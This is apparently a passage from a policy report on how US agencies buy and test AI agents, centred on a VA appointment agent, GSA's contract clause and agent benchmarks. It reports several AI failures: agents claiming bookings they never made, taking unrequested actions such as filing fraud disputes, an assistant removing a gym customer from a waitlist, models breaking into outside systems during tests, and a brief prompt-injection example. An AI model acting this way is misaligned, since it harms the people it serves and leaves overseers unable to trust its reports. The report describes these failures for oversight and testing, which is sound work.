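OMB's rules for high-impact AI bind the agency, not the company that sells it the software. For example, the VA may not learn in time that the model behind an agent has changed unless the contract requires the vendor to give notice. After signing, an agency can still ask for more, but the vendor can refuse or charge extra.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI tool to help communities plan how to reduce damage from disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one, which limited the AI terms it could add. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they therefore could not require the vendor to do further testing after the award to improve the tool. FEMA has since retired the tool, though GAO did not say that the lack of further testing was the reason.

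### What buyers told GAO

The FEMA case comes from the study of AI purchasing that GAO published in April. GAO examined 13 purchases at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, GSA and the VA, along with 44 related contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. It picked the purchases for variety, so the study can't show how common any given problem is across the government. But officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, described difficulties in the same six areas.

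| Problem area | Example |
|---|---|
| Too few experts | The VA team behind the automated disability claims system struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | FEMA could not share an AI tool's damage assessments with state partners because it had not obtained the rights |
| Slow purchasing | VA leaders said a contract under the standard federal rules can take two years to award |
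| Vague requirements | The Defense Department funded Maven, which looks for possible targets in images, without clear requirements, and officials could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries |
| Testing | NIST officials said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet |
| Price | Army officials said buyers often count the cost of training a model and forget the computing it needs afterwards |

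Agencies sometimes get AI they did not ask for. GSA, for example, bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot. GAO acknowledged that agencies can get new features faster this way, but warned that a contract without AI terms carries a higher risk of unexpected costs and declining reliability. An enterprise licence makes such additions more likely, because the vendor can offer a new agent to staff who already have accounts.

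The VA team also told GAO that the department's standard contract language for AI was out of date and did not protect veterans' information well enough. Other VA officials had dropped a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in survey answers, because the improvement did not justify the cost. They kept no record of what they had learned, although the department was buying other AI for suicide prevention. None of the four agencies required staff to record such lessons. All four agreed to require it, but the VA signed its Salesforce agreement just three months later.

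### What OMB tells agencies to put in

OMB issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, or M-25-22, on the same day as its rules for high-impact AI. According to GAO, it directs agencies to include contract terms on the use of government data, ownership of intellectual property, privacy and dependence on one vendor. When inviting bids, agencies should encourage offers that have clear licences and prices and let them move their data and models elsewhere. If a system is likely to have a high-impact use, the agency should tell bidders early what documents they will have to supply.

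The memo also encourages agencies to test a product before awarding the contract and to keep testing it afterwards. For independent tests, agencies should use data that the vendor cannot see and that closely resembles the data in real use. For example, a vendor that knows the test calls for a scheduling agent can tune the agent to pass them.

Most of this guidance lists the subjects a contract should cover but lets agencies set the numbers. So a contract could include a term on leaving the vendor and still give the agency too little time to move.

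M-26-04, the later memo on "unbiased AI principles", adds neutrality requirements to carry out a July 2025 executive order against buying AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the memo imposed transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors and directed agencies to revise their purchasing policies. GSA's June draft contract clause, which followed the memo, required a model to be truthful, prioritize historical accuracy, acknowledge uncertainty and not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas".

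Ideology will rarely come up when a veteran reschedules an appointment, but acknowledging uncertainty could matter a great deal if the agent can't find a referral and might guess instead of telling the caller.

### GSA's standard clause

GSA has spent most of 2026 writing a standard clause for buying language models, GSAR 552.239-7001. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and applied to any contract for AI capabilities. After industry objected, GSA published a narrower draft in June and took comments until 3 August. It released the final text at the end of September, and the clause took effect on 19 October.

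GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation" from its regulations (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). That makes it GSA policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which is not yet scheduled. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

The final clause explicitly covers "agentic systems" if the language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). If the clause conflicts with a vendor's terms of service, the clause prevails.

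It probably does not govern the VA's Salesforce agreement. The VA signed in July, before the final text existed, and bought through NASA's purchasing arrangement rather than GSA's. The VA may have negotiated similar terms itself, but the contract is not public.

Vendors objected most to being responsible for other companies. Baker Botts, a law firm, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells the VA a tool for analysing documents. Under the March draft, the company would have had to vouch for its model supplier's compliance, even though it had bought access to the model on standard online terms it could not negotiate. BSA, a software industry group, said companies that build services on language models would probably be unable to comply, and asked GSA to exempt them unless they make custom systems for the government. But this would have exempted many of the companies that agencies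 deal with.

Palantir, which sells data analysis software, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major objections to the June draft, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Companies' complaints included the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA gave way on much of this by cutting the list of neutrality principles, easing the rules for fully open models and limiting subcontractor duties to subcontractors that handle government data.

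*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that critics of the drafts mostly welcomed the result. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, still saw "several areas" that could discourage vendors from selling to the government. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to a remaining line that lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", because nobody can be sure what that means.

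### What the agent may do, and how often it may fail

GSA wrote its clause mainly to protect data, so an agency buying an agent needs to add terms about what the agent does, starting with a list of permitted actions. A scheduling agent might be allowed to move a routine visit within the doctor's dates, but not to cancel a referral. On a platform such as Agentforce, the agency sets these limits itself, so the contract should require the vendor to make the software enforce them whatever text the model produces. The contract should also require new features to be switched off when they arrive. Otherwise, the agency could unexpectedly get a chatbot, as GSA did, but one that can change patients' records. This rule means the agency has to review each new feature and may wait months for a useful one.

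Error limits in the contract give the agency grounds to withhold payment or stop the agent without first proving harm. Each serious kind of error needs its own limit. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 calls, 200 of them urgent, and treats 100 of the urgent calls as routine. If it handles every other call correctly, it is 99 per cent accurate overall, even though it missed half of the urgent calls.

The limits also need figures, which most of the performance measures in the VA's renegotiated Oracle contract lack. GAO found that Maven's officials were adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts after learning that they could not enforce vague ones.

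A vendor can reasonably object that the agency writes the agent's instructions and may itself cause the errors. One answer is to apply the limit to an agreed set-up and recheck it whenever either side makes a change. The vendor will still charge for the risk. The agency also has to pay people to check a sample of calls, because the vendor has an incentive to undercount its own errors.

### When the model changes

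GSA's clause gives the vendor two duties, but neither guarantees that the agency will be warned before every change. The vendor must report a material change within seven calendar days if it makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards. The seven days run from when the vendor identifies the change, as *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out, so the agent may already have taken thousands of calls with the altered model.

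Before the vendor replaces a model, it must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency try the new one while the old one still runs. The agency should get at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The rule is weaker when another company controls the model's retirement, as is usually the case on Agentforce. The vendor then has five business days to pass on that company's notice, and must use its best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available.

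A vendor that takes all five business days to pass on a notice can still leave an agency enough time. On 30 September Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, so the agency would have had nearly eight weeks. But Zava warns that for a buyer without its own tests, "an evaluation window is just a countdown". The agency would need a set of calls ready to run and people to judge the results.

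An agent contract could go further and bar the vendor from using a new model with patients until it passes the agency's tests. If the old model becomes unavailable before then, staff would take the calls. This would prevent the worst surprises, but the vendor would have to run two models for a while, and the agency might keep an older model after a safer one is available. The agency would also have to keep enough trained staff to cover the phones, which would reduce the savings that justified the purchase.

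### Logs, incidents and subcontractors

Without logs, an agency can't tell whether the agent or the patient made the mistake that led to a missed appointment. For agents, GSA's clause requires a summary of the recorded steps, the choice of model, the sources the system retrieved and access by human reviewers. The agency must be able to get this through a documented software interface. But according to Zava, the duty applies only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. If a required function is missing at the start, the vendor can promise its best efforts to build it and offer a temporary substitute.

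A vendor whose product records little may therefore have to provide few records. An agency can avoid this by listing in the contract the events the product must log, such as every change to a booking and the booking system's response. Detailed logs take up storage and contain patients' health information, so a leak would do more damage. Before the first call, the agency should settle who can read the logs and how long the vendor must keep them.

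The clause also gives vendors 72 hours to report a material violation of its terms. An agent could book the wrong patient without violating those terms, so an agency needs its own definition of an incident. The definition could include any change to the wrong person's record, any urgent symptom the agent filed as routine, and any similar fault the vendor finds at another customer. Reports about other customers would be especially useful, because a fault at a private hospital might affect the VA the same day. Vendors will be reluctant to discuss other customers' problems, but they could describe a fault without naming the customer. Too broad a definition would overwhelm the agency with minor reports.

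Subcontractor duties should stop the main contractor from shifting blame to companies that didn't sign the contract. GSA's final clause requires the main contractor to use its "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors and to pass the clause's duties on to them. But Wiley notes that the clause defines a subcontractor as a company that handles government data in connection with the contract. When Amazon hosts a model for Salesforce, the model's developer may receive none of that data, so the clause could fail to cover the company that can alter or retire the model.

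A reseller like V3Gate can hold the contract without being able to see or change what the agent does. An agency should therefore have Salesforce itself sign for the duties only Salesforce can perform. Some small suppliers may decline to bid on such terms, and others will raise their prices, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest terms for agents that deal with symptoms or decide claims.

### Stopping the agent, paying for failure and leaving

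The final clause lets the government suspend a language model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem, as Will reported. A broad right to suspend lets an agency stop a harmful agent without first establishing who is at fault.

The right to suspend an agent is less useful if the agency can only turn off everything at once, so the contract should require the vendor to provide controls for turning off individual functions. A clinic might want to stop an agent from cancelling visits but let it keep giving out opening hours. The contract should also settle whether the agency pays during a suspension. Under an annual licence, a hospital could otherwise pay for both an idle agent and the staff who replace it, and managers who expect to pay twice may wait too long to stop the agent.

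GSA capped the vendor's liability for the cost of shutting down a system at 25 per cent of the affected order. The cap applies when the government ends a contract because of the vendor's failure. It does not determine who compensates a patient whose urgent call went to the wrong queue. Liability law determines what the patient can claim, but the contract can specify how the agency and vendor split that cost.

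A vendor that pays for some of the harm its software causes has a stronger reason to prevent it. Unlimited liability might deter all but the largest companies, which would raise their prices to cover the risk. It would be fairer for the vendor to pay for harm caused by faults in its platform or unannounced model changes, and for the agency to pay for harm caused by errors in its own instructions. The parties would need good logs to determine which of these caused the harm.

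When a contract ends, GSA's clause requires the vendor to delete the government's data permanently and document the deletion. This includes models the vendor has adjusted with government data and the software's search indexes. The agency can direct otherwise in writing, and should usually ask for copies before the vendor deletes anything. To rebuild an agent elsewhere, the agency needs the instructions, settings, test calls and logs in a form that another company's software can read. M-25-22 encourages such portability, but some of the work will still be specific to the old platform. An agency can find out how much by moving one simple agent to a rival's platform before the first renewal, though it would have to pay for both systems during the trial.

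### Paying per user, per action or per result

Prices also influence how an agent behaves, because the vendor will improve whatever earns it more.

| The vendor charges for | The vendor earns more when | What the agency should check |
|---|---|---|
| Each user | The agency buys more licences, whether or not staff use them | How many accounts are idle |
| Each action or token | The agent takes more steps | Long calls and repeated searches |
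| Each result, such as a resolved call | More calls count as resolved | Callers who gave up, and urgent calls that never reached a nurse |

Licence fees are predictable, but they can be expensive when the seller chooses the unit it charges for. Officials working on a new Army combat vehicle told GAO about proposals to license targeting AI for around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The licences alone would have cost more than $500 million a year. The Army rejected the proposals and is looking for a cheaper option. Charging per user also makes little sense for an agent that serves the public, since a veteran who phones twice a year doesn't need an account.

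GSA chose to pay by usage for USAi, a service that gives federal employees access to several companies' chatbots, because it did not expect most employees to use it much. It also arranged different prices for simple and complex requests, and was testing whether new versions of the models justified their often much higher prices. When an agency pays for an agent by usage, the vendor has little reason to remove a pointless record search, so the agency would want to cap the charge for a single call.

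Paying for results can work against an agency's goals if the contract defines a result poorly, even though this kind of payment seems to fit those goals best. If the vendor earns $2 for each call the AI agent finishes alone and nothing for a transfer, it loses that payment whenever the agent passes a worried caller to a nurse. The vendor may even be paid when a caller hangs up in frustration. Medicare's WISeR pilot has a related problem, because its contractors earn a share of the spending they avert.

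For a phone line that takes calls about symptoms, the agency would do better to pay the vendor the same amount for every call, whether the agent finishes it or transfers it, and to deduct money for serious errors. This could cost more than paying only for calls the agent completes, because the agency would also pay for some calls that its own staff finish, but the vendor would have no financial reason to keep a sick caller away from a nurse.

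### Who decides what the model may do?

Model suppliers usually limit how customers may use their models, and these limits can conflict with what a government wants to do. In early 2026 the Defense Department told Anthropic to let it use the company's model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The administration then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

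Both sides have serious arguments. Congress and the courts decide what the government may do, and an elected government, unlike a software company, can be voted out. A department also can't base its plans on a tool that its supplier may restrict in an emergency. On the other hand, a use may be lawful only because Congress has not yet considered it, and a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. Companies can ordinarily refuse to sell a product for uses they think it is unfit for. The government can buy from someone else, but in this case it also stopped civilian agencies from using Anthropic's models for work unrelated to weapons or surveillance.

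GSA's March draft would have written the government's position into ordinary contracts. It required an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" use, Gibson Dunn (2026) reported. The June draft instead limited the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring. The March draft also barred AI systems from refusing a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies, but GSA removed that term in June, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

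Civilian agencies can buy from Anthropic again under the discounted October agreement that Wilkinson described, but the discount is not evidence that either side has changed its position on the disputed uses.

Usage limits can also affect a clinic's phone line. If a caller says they have taken too many pills and the model declines to discuss drug doses, the caller may be refused help when they need a nurse. The contract should require the vendor to disclose every supplier's usage limits before the award and to notify the agency when those limits change, so the agency can test for such refusals and send those calls to a person.

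## How can an agent be tested before it handles real cases?

A contract can give an agency the right to test an agent, but the agency still has to design the test. A good score on a set of questions with known answers, like the exams companies use to compare their models, is weak evidence of how an agent will perform. GAO warned in its 2025 briefing on agents that many existing test methods are unsuitable because they do not measure how an agent interacts with the systems around it.

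A language model might correctly answer every written question about a clinic's rescheduling rules, yet the agent built on it might cancel a veteran's Tuesday visit, fail to book the replacement on Thursday and report success. An examiner who read only the conversation would pass the agent. Errors also carry forward. If the agent opens the wrong patient's record at the second step, every later step is wrong too, however well the agent performs it.

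The same request can also produce different results each time an agent handles it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and found that models able to solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. They had switched off the random choice of words where the software allowed it, but results still varied for reasons such as the way a busy server groups its calculations. A single successful demonstration is therefore poor evidence that an agent will succeed again.

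### How small error rates add up

Suppose moving an appointment takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If failures are independent and the agent never recovers from one, it has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) of completing all ten. Similarly, an agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of independent tries has about a 43 per cent chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row.

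An agent's failures tend to cluster in the same tasks. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 135 administrative tasks, such as requesting an insurer's approval or appealing a refused claim, and divided them into 1,698 checks, an average of between 12 and 13 per task. An agent using GPT-5.4 passed 82.8 per cent of the checks. If its failures had been independent, it would have completed about 9 per cent of the tasks, but it completed 26.7 per cent, according to Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a page that tracks scores on the test.

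If an agent's failures cluster in one kind of case, a buyer who looks for the pattern can plan around it. An agent with a 90 per cent average might fail at random on one call in ten, or it might handle nine kinds of call perfectly and always fail on the tenth, such as calls from patients who need an interpreter. In the second case, the agency could send those calls to staff. But if it looks only at the average, the same patients will get bad service every time they ring.

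The agency also needs to know how much a test without any failures proves. If the agent's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the usual 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. A test of 3,000 calls without a failure therefore supports at most the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A single failure in those calls would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

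The VA has about 82 million appointments a year. If an agent handled all of them, had one chance to make an error in each, and failed at the highest rate the test allows, 1 in 1,000, it would make 82,000 errors. Its true error rate could be far lower, and the VA has not said it will give agents all its appointments. The rate could also be higher if real callers are more difficult than the test callers.

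The bound depends on the trials being independent and representative. A tester who runs 100 scripts 30 times each has 3,000 trials, but if none of the scripts includes a daughter calling for her father, the test provides no evidence about such calls. Even a large sample may contain few rare cases. If 2 per cent of callers have an urgent symptom, a sample of 3,000 calls contains about 60 urgent ones. If the agent handles all 60 correctly, the tester can conclude only that it probably misses fewer than 5 per cent of urgent calls.

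### Tests with simulated customers

Researchers have built tests that check what an agent does as well as what it writes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to play a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent receives a policy to follow and tools that can read and change a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the only correct result under the policy and checks whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

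They also introduced a measure called pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent would succeed k times out of k. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61 per cent of the shop tasks in one try and on about 25 per cent eight times in a row. *𝜏-knowledge*, a paper from Sierra, the company behind the test, reports that the best models now routinely pass more than 80 per cent of the older tasks on the first try.

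In *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), Salesforce researchers filled a Salesforce system with invented business records and tested agents on 19 kinds of task, including sending a case to the right queue. The best agent completed about 58 per cent of tasks when the request contained everything it needed, but only 35 per cent when it had to get the details from a simulated user over several turns. In nine of the 20 failures the researchers examined from the strongest model, the agent had not asked for all the information it needed. An agent handling veterans' appointments would also need to ask for missing details, because a message such as "I can't make Tuesday" leaves most of them out.

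Huang and colleagues also asked the agents for other customers' personal details and for internal company information. With standard instructions, every model refused fewer than 3 per cent of these requests. Refusals rose when the agents were explicitly told to protect confidential data. The strongest model then refused 24 per cent, but its score on two ordinary customer-service tasks fell from 39 to 33 per cent. The models are old, and newer ones may well refuse more often, but the result supports enforcing access limits in software.

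### What agents could do in 2026

Newer tests give agents more rules to find and apply. In Sierra's test, the agent works for a bank and has to search 698 documents, and the average task requires information from 18.6 of them. The best agent passed 25.5 per cent of tasks in March 2026. GPT-5.5 has since passed 37.4 per cent in a single try, and 20.6 per cent on all four of four tries. Sierra found that many models carried out the right actions and then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer had only needed a new card. A scheduling agent that did the same might move one appointment as asked and then cancel another without permission.

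*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 health administration tasks, which involved requesting approval for treatment, reviewing such requests for an insurer, and managing patients' care. Agents had a handbook of 1,290 documents and worked in copies of 20 health-care programs, where they could not undo a step once they had passed a case on. The best agent completed 28 per cent of tasks in one try, and no agent completed 20 per cent of them in all three of three tries. When agents did all the tasks in a single session, the success rate fell to 3.8 per cent, which suggests that a phone agent should start a new session for each call.

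These tasks, which took people 21 steps on average, are harder than rescheduling a routine visit. Scores depend heavily on how the tester sets up the agent. Steel.dev reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8 per cent of the tasks in Bedi and colleagues' test when it was given only screenshots, and 51.9 per cent when it was given a structured description of each page. Task-specific instructions raised some agents' scores above 90 per cent. By June, Claude Mythos 5 had also reached 51.9 per cent, but on Anthropic's own version of the test, which is not directly comparable with the original.

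Companies have since released newer models, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. Even a current score could not replace a test of the VA's own agent.

If the agent will answer a phone line, the agency also has to test it with spoken calls. *τ-Voice* found that voice agents completed 31 to 51 per cent of 278 customer-service tasks with clear audio, while a model working in text completed 85 per cent. Sierra reports that the best voice score rose from 30 per cent in August 2025 to 67 per cent in April 2026. Even so, an agency that tests its agent by typing will probably overestimate how well it handles calls.

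### Simulated customers are too easy

Tests with simulated customers can overstate how well an agent will do with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference by having 451 people play the customer in 165 of the shop and airline tasks. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. Short replies made up 29 per cent of people's turns but 1 per cent of those from one widely used simulator. The simulators also tended to give all their details at once and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes.

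The people often disagreed with the automatic score, judging 33 per cent of the conversations it passed to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6 per cent of those it failed to be successes. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which compares databases too strictly and cannot distinguish a task the agent completed from a request it rightly refused. But some of the people may have been wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may believe an agent that reports a change it never made. A good test therefore needs both the database check and the customer's opinion.

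The participants were playing a role, and most were English speakers in the United States. Veterans who are ill, worried or hard of hearing could differ from the simulators even more than the participants did.

### Testing the appointment agent in stages

The VA could test its appointment agent in stages of increasing risk, starting with a few thousand past requests that neither the vendor nor the staff who set up the agent have seen. This would be in line with OMB's advice on independent tests. Practice on similar tasks can raise scores. When Bedi and colleagues trained an open-source model on 100 tasks, its success rate on tasks not used in training rose by 23 percentage points.

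Old recordings can show whether the agent takes down the right date, finds the doctor's instructions and notices a symptom, but not how it would conduct the conversation, because the recorded patient is answering a clerk's questions. Experienced schedulers also have to check the answer key, since the clerk may have booked the wrong slot. Researchers' answer keys can contain errors too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Princeton's *Benchmark* explains that some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy said it must not cancel. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that the later version it used includes more than 75 fixes to the shop and airline tasks.

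### A sealed copy of the systems

The agent can next work in a copy of the scheduling system, with invented patients and no connection to live records, the phone network or the internet. The copy has to actually be isolated, because Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

In the copy, simulated callers can make thousands of calls overnight, and testers can reset the database after each one. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For the VA, those people should include older veterans, people with strong accents and relatives who often call on a patient's behalf.

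Testers should also check how the agent handles faults and changes in its inputs. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into tools, changed data formats and reworded each request five ways. Most models still performed well when a tool failed, but many did worse when a request was reworded. A clinic could test whether an agent handles "I need to move my appointment" and "I can't make it Tuesday" equally well. Hostile inputs, such as hidden instructions in a document, need separate security tests.

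Testers need to check what the agent did during a call as well as the final state of the calendar. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could return a customer's purchase without asking for confirmation and still pass, because the database would look right. The VA would need to check that the agent verified the caller before opening the record and got the veteran's agreement before changing the booking. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole run for this reason, and notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic.

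### Silent running beside staff

Once the agent works well in the copy, the VA can let it follow real calls while a clerk handles them. The agent records what it would do at each point but has no permission to change anything. A reviewer then examines every case where the agent and the clerk disagreed and a sample where they agreed, since both could be wrong in those too.

Silent running exposes the agent to the real mix of callers, including those the test scripts left out. It would also give the VA an error rate for its own staff, measured the same way as the agent's. But the clerk still asks the questions, so the agent never has to recover from a misunderstanding it caused. This stage also sends real patients' information through the vendor's system, so the VA would have to finish its security and privacy checks first.

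### A pilot with limits

The first live calls could be limited to one clinic, during working hours, and to routine follow-up visits that the agent reschedules within dates the doctor has set. A clerk should be ready to take over, and veterans should be able to ask for one. In the first weeks, staff could check every calendar change against the call recording before the old slot goes to someone else. They could also call back some of the people who hung up, because they leave no booking to check.

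A pilot this small takes time to produce much evidence. At 60 calls a day, a clinic would need 50 working days to reach 3,000 calls. Managers may want to expand sooner if the first few weeks go well. The VA should therefore write down the pilot's size, end date and conditions for expansion before it starts, especially because OMB gives no figures for these.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a sealed pilot to full use. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1 per cent of the time can still have a good average. If the contract sets a separate limit for each serious error, the VA could use the same limits to decide when to expand the agent's use. The figures below are examples that show how much testing a limit requires.

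| Error | Example limit | Clean trials needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the wrong patient's record | 1 in 10,000 calls | 30,000 calls |
| Reports a booking that does not exist | 1 in 1,000 bookings | 3,000 bookings |
| Treats an urgent symptom as routine | 1 in 100 urgent calls | 300 urgent calls, or about 15,000 ordinary calls if 2 per cent are urgent |
| Passes a simple request to staff unnecessarily | 1 in 10 simple requests | 30 simple requests |

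No single clinic could supply 30,000 calls quickly, so most of the evidence for the strictest limit would have to come from the sealed copy. Chen and colleagues' best agent cost $6.47 per attempt. At that price, 30,000 attempts would cost about $194,000, or about 0.04% of the yearly spending allowed under a $533 million-a-year contract. Writing realistic cases and paying people to check the results would probably cost more than running the agent. Testers can include far more calls about urgent symptoms than a clinic normally gets, as long as they report the results for those calls separately.

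Very strict error limits can also do harm. If clerks book the wrong patient once in 2,000 calls, an agency that insists on 1 in 10,000 may keep using clerks for these calls for another year, even if an agent makes fewer mistakes. An agency could reasonably require an agent to make each serious error no more often than staff do, and clearly less often if the error is hard to spot or reverse. Once the agent meets the limits, the VA could add more clinics before adding new tasks. It would rerun the relevant tests in the sealed copy whenever the agent got a new task, tool or model.

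### Turning results into an argument

Even thousands of test results do not show on their own that an agent is safe to use. An assurance case is a structured argument from the evidence to a specific safety claim, with its assumptions stated. Engineers have long used similar documents, often called safety cases, for railways and nuclear plants.

For the appointment agent, one claim might be that when it moves a routine follow-up visit at this clinic, it changes the wrong patient's record in fewer than 1 in 1,000 calls. The argument could be that the software blocks the agent from opening any record except the verified caller's, and that the identity check works. To support the first point, the VA could offer a review of the permissions and a series of failed attempts to reach another record. To support the second, it could show that the agent never verified the wrong person in 3,000 calls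 in the sealed copy, many of them involving patients with similar names.

The main weakness of test calls is that the callers may not resemble real ones. Suppose a son who shares his father's name calls to move his father's appointment. Both are veterans, and when the agent asks for a date of birth, the son gives his own. The agent verifies the son and moves the son's appointment. The permissions worked as intended, and 3,000 test calls without an error would not rule out this mistake if every test caller was calling about their own appointment.

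The VA could respond by including calls from relatives in the tests, or by having the agent ask whose appointment it is and transfer to staff any call made for someone else. If it chose the transfer, the claim would cover only people who call for themselves, and the agency would need evidence that the agent recognises when a call is for someone else. Writing the argument down makes this gap easier to find. It can also make a poor test look rigorous, especially if the vendor writes the argument and picks the evidence. Someone other than the argument's author should therefore look for ways the claim could be false.

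### Who can test independently?

The vendor and the people who chose or set up the agent all have reasons to want it to pass, so it also needs an independent test. The vendor should still run its own tests because it knows the platform best. The independent test could be run by a VA office outside the project, another federal body such as NIST, a university, or a commercial laboratory paid by the agency rather than the vendor. The inspector general could review the results, but if they designed the test, they would later have to audit their own work.

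Testing an agent takes knowledge of both software and clinics. Without help from people who know hospital work, a laboratory might write a test that misses problems a scheduler sees every week. Bedi and colleagues spent more than 100 hours watching hospital staff work before they built their copies of the programs, and they had two experts in hospital billing review 40 of the tasks. Chen and colleagues wrote their handbook with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine.

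Independent testers need the finished agent, with the same instructions, tools, permissions and model version it will have when it deals with patients. They also need an isolated copy of the scheduling system that they can reset, a way to run thousands of calls automatically, and a record of every tool the agent used and every change it made. They don't need to see inside the model for this work. The vendor has to tell them if it changes anything during the test, because otherwise they would be combining results from two different agents.

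Vendors may fear that outsiders will reveal trade secrets or publish misleading figures. A confidentiality agreement can protect the platform's code, and the vendor can have a few weeks to correct factual mistakes, but it should not be able to block publication of the results. If the agent's failures are not published, another hospital that buys it would have to discover them while using it with its own patients.

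## What does a security authorisation leave uncovered?

In its July announcement, Salesforce promised the VA "FedRAMP High-authorized and HIPAA-ready AI agents". Both labels are about protecting information, so an agent could qualify for both and still book a cancer patient's visit three weeks late.

### What the labels mean

FedRAMP saves each agency from examining the same cloud service from scratch. An independent assessor checks the service against security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which cover areas such as encryption, logins, staff screening and backups. The High level has about 400 controls and is meant for systems whose failure could do severe or catastrophic harm. After approval, the supplier must keep scanning for known flaws and fixing them.

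The approval covers a defined set of software and servers, and leaves the agency some of the work, such as deciding who gets an account. It does not automatically extend to everything the agency connects to the service, so the VA would have to check that the language model behind an agent, and each tool the agent calls, are part of what was approved.

An authorisation to operate is the agency's own decision. A senior official reviews the evidence, including any FedRAMP material, and formally accepts the remaining risk. That official is then responsible, but can only weigh the risks described in the file. If the file describes an agent that only moves appointments, and staff later let it close referrals too, the official has in effect accepted a risk that was not in the file. A major change should prompt another review, but staff may not see enabling a new action in a settings menu as a major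 change.

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, limits how hospitals, insurers and their contractors may use and disclose patients' information, and requires them to protect it. No government body certifies products as compliant, so "HIPAA-ready" is Salesforce's description of its own software. The phrase usually means that a product has the security features a hospital needs and that the vendor will sign the contract HIPAA requires of companies handling patient data. Compliance still depends on how the hospital uses the product. A hospital whose agent reads a diagnosis to the wrong caller has disclosed patient information, even if the agent is HIPAA-ready.

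| Label | Who grants or asserts it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | The FedRAMP programme, using an independent assessor's findings | The security of a cloud service | Whether the agency's agent follows the doctor's instructions |
| Authorisation to operate | A senior official of the agency | The security risk of running a particular system there | Whether the agent's actions are right for the patient |
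| HIPAA-ready | The vendor | Features and contract terms that help a customer comply | Whether the customer does comply |

Security reviews traditionally cover confidentiality (outsiders can't read the information), integrity (nobody alters it improperly) and availability (staff can get it when they need it). In practice, integrity controls mostly check whether an account had permission to make a change. They may not catch a wrong booking by a scheduling agent, because the agent has permission to change bookings. The fault in Columbus also kept a missed appointment out of the schedulers' queue without a break-in.

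An agent can also do harm while trying to complete the task its user set. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. The gym's system was partly at fault because it let one customer's assistant change another customer's place. At a clinic, a similar action could remove a patient from the waiting list for a scan.

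### A birthday party in the calendar

An agent can mistake text in the material it reads for instructions, a problem called prompt injection. Suppose a veteran emails a clinic a letter asking to move an appointment, and a grandson has added a line, as a joke, asking any software that reads the letter to call the new appointment "birthday party". A clerk would ignore the line, but an agent might rename the appointment.

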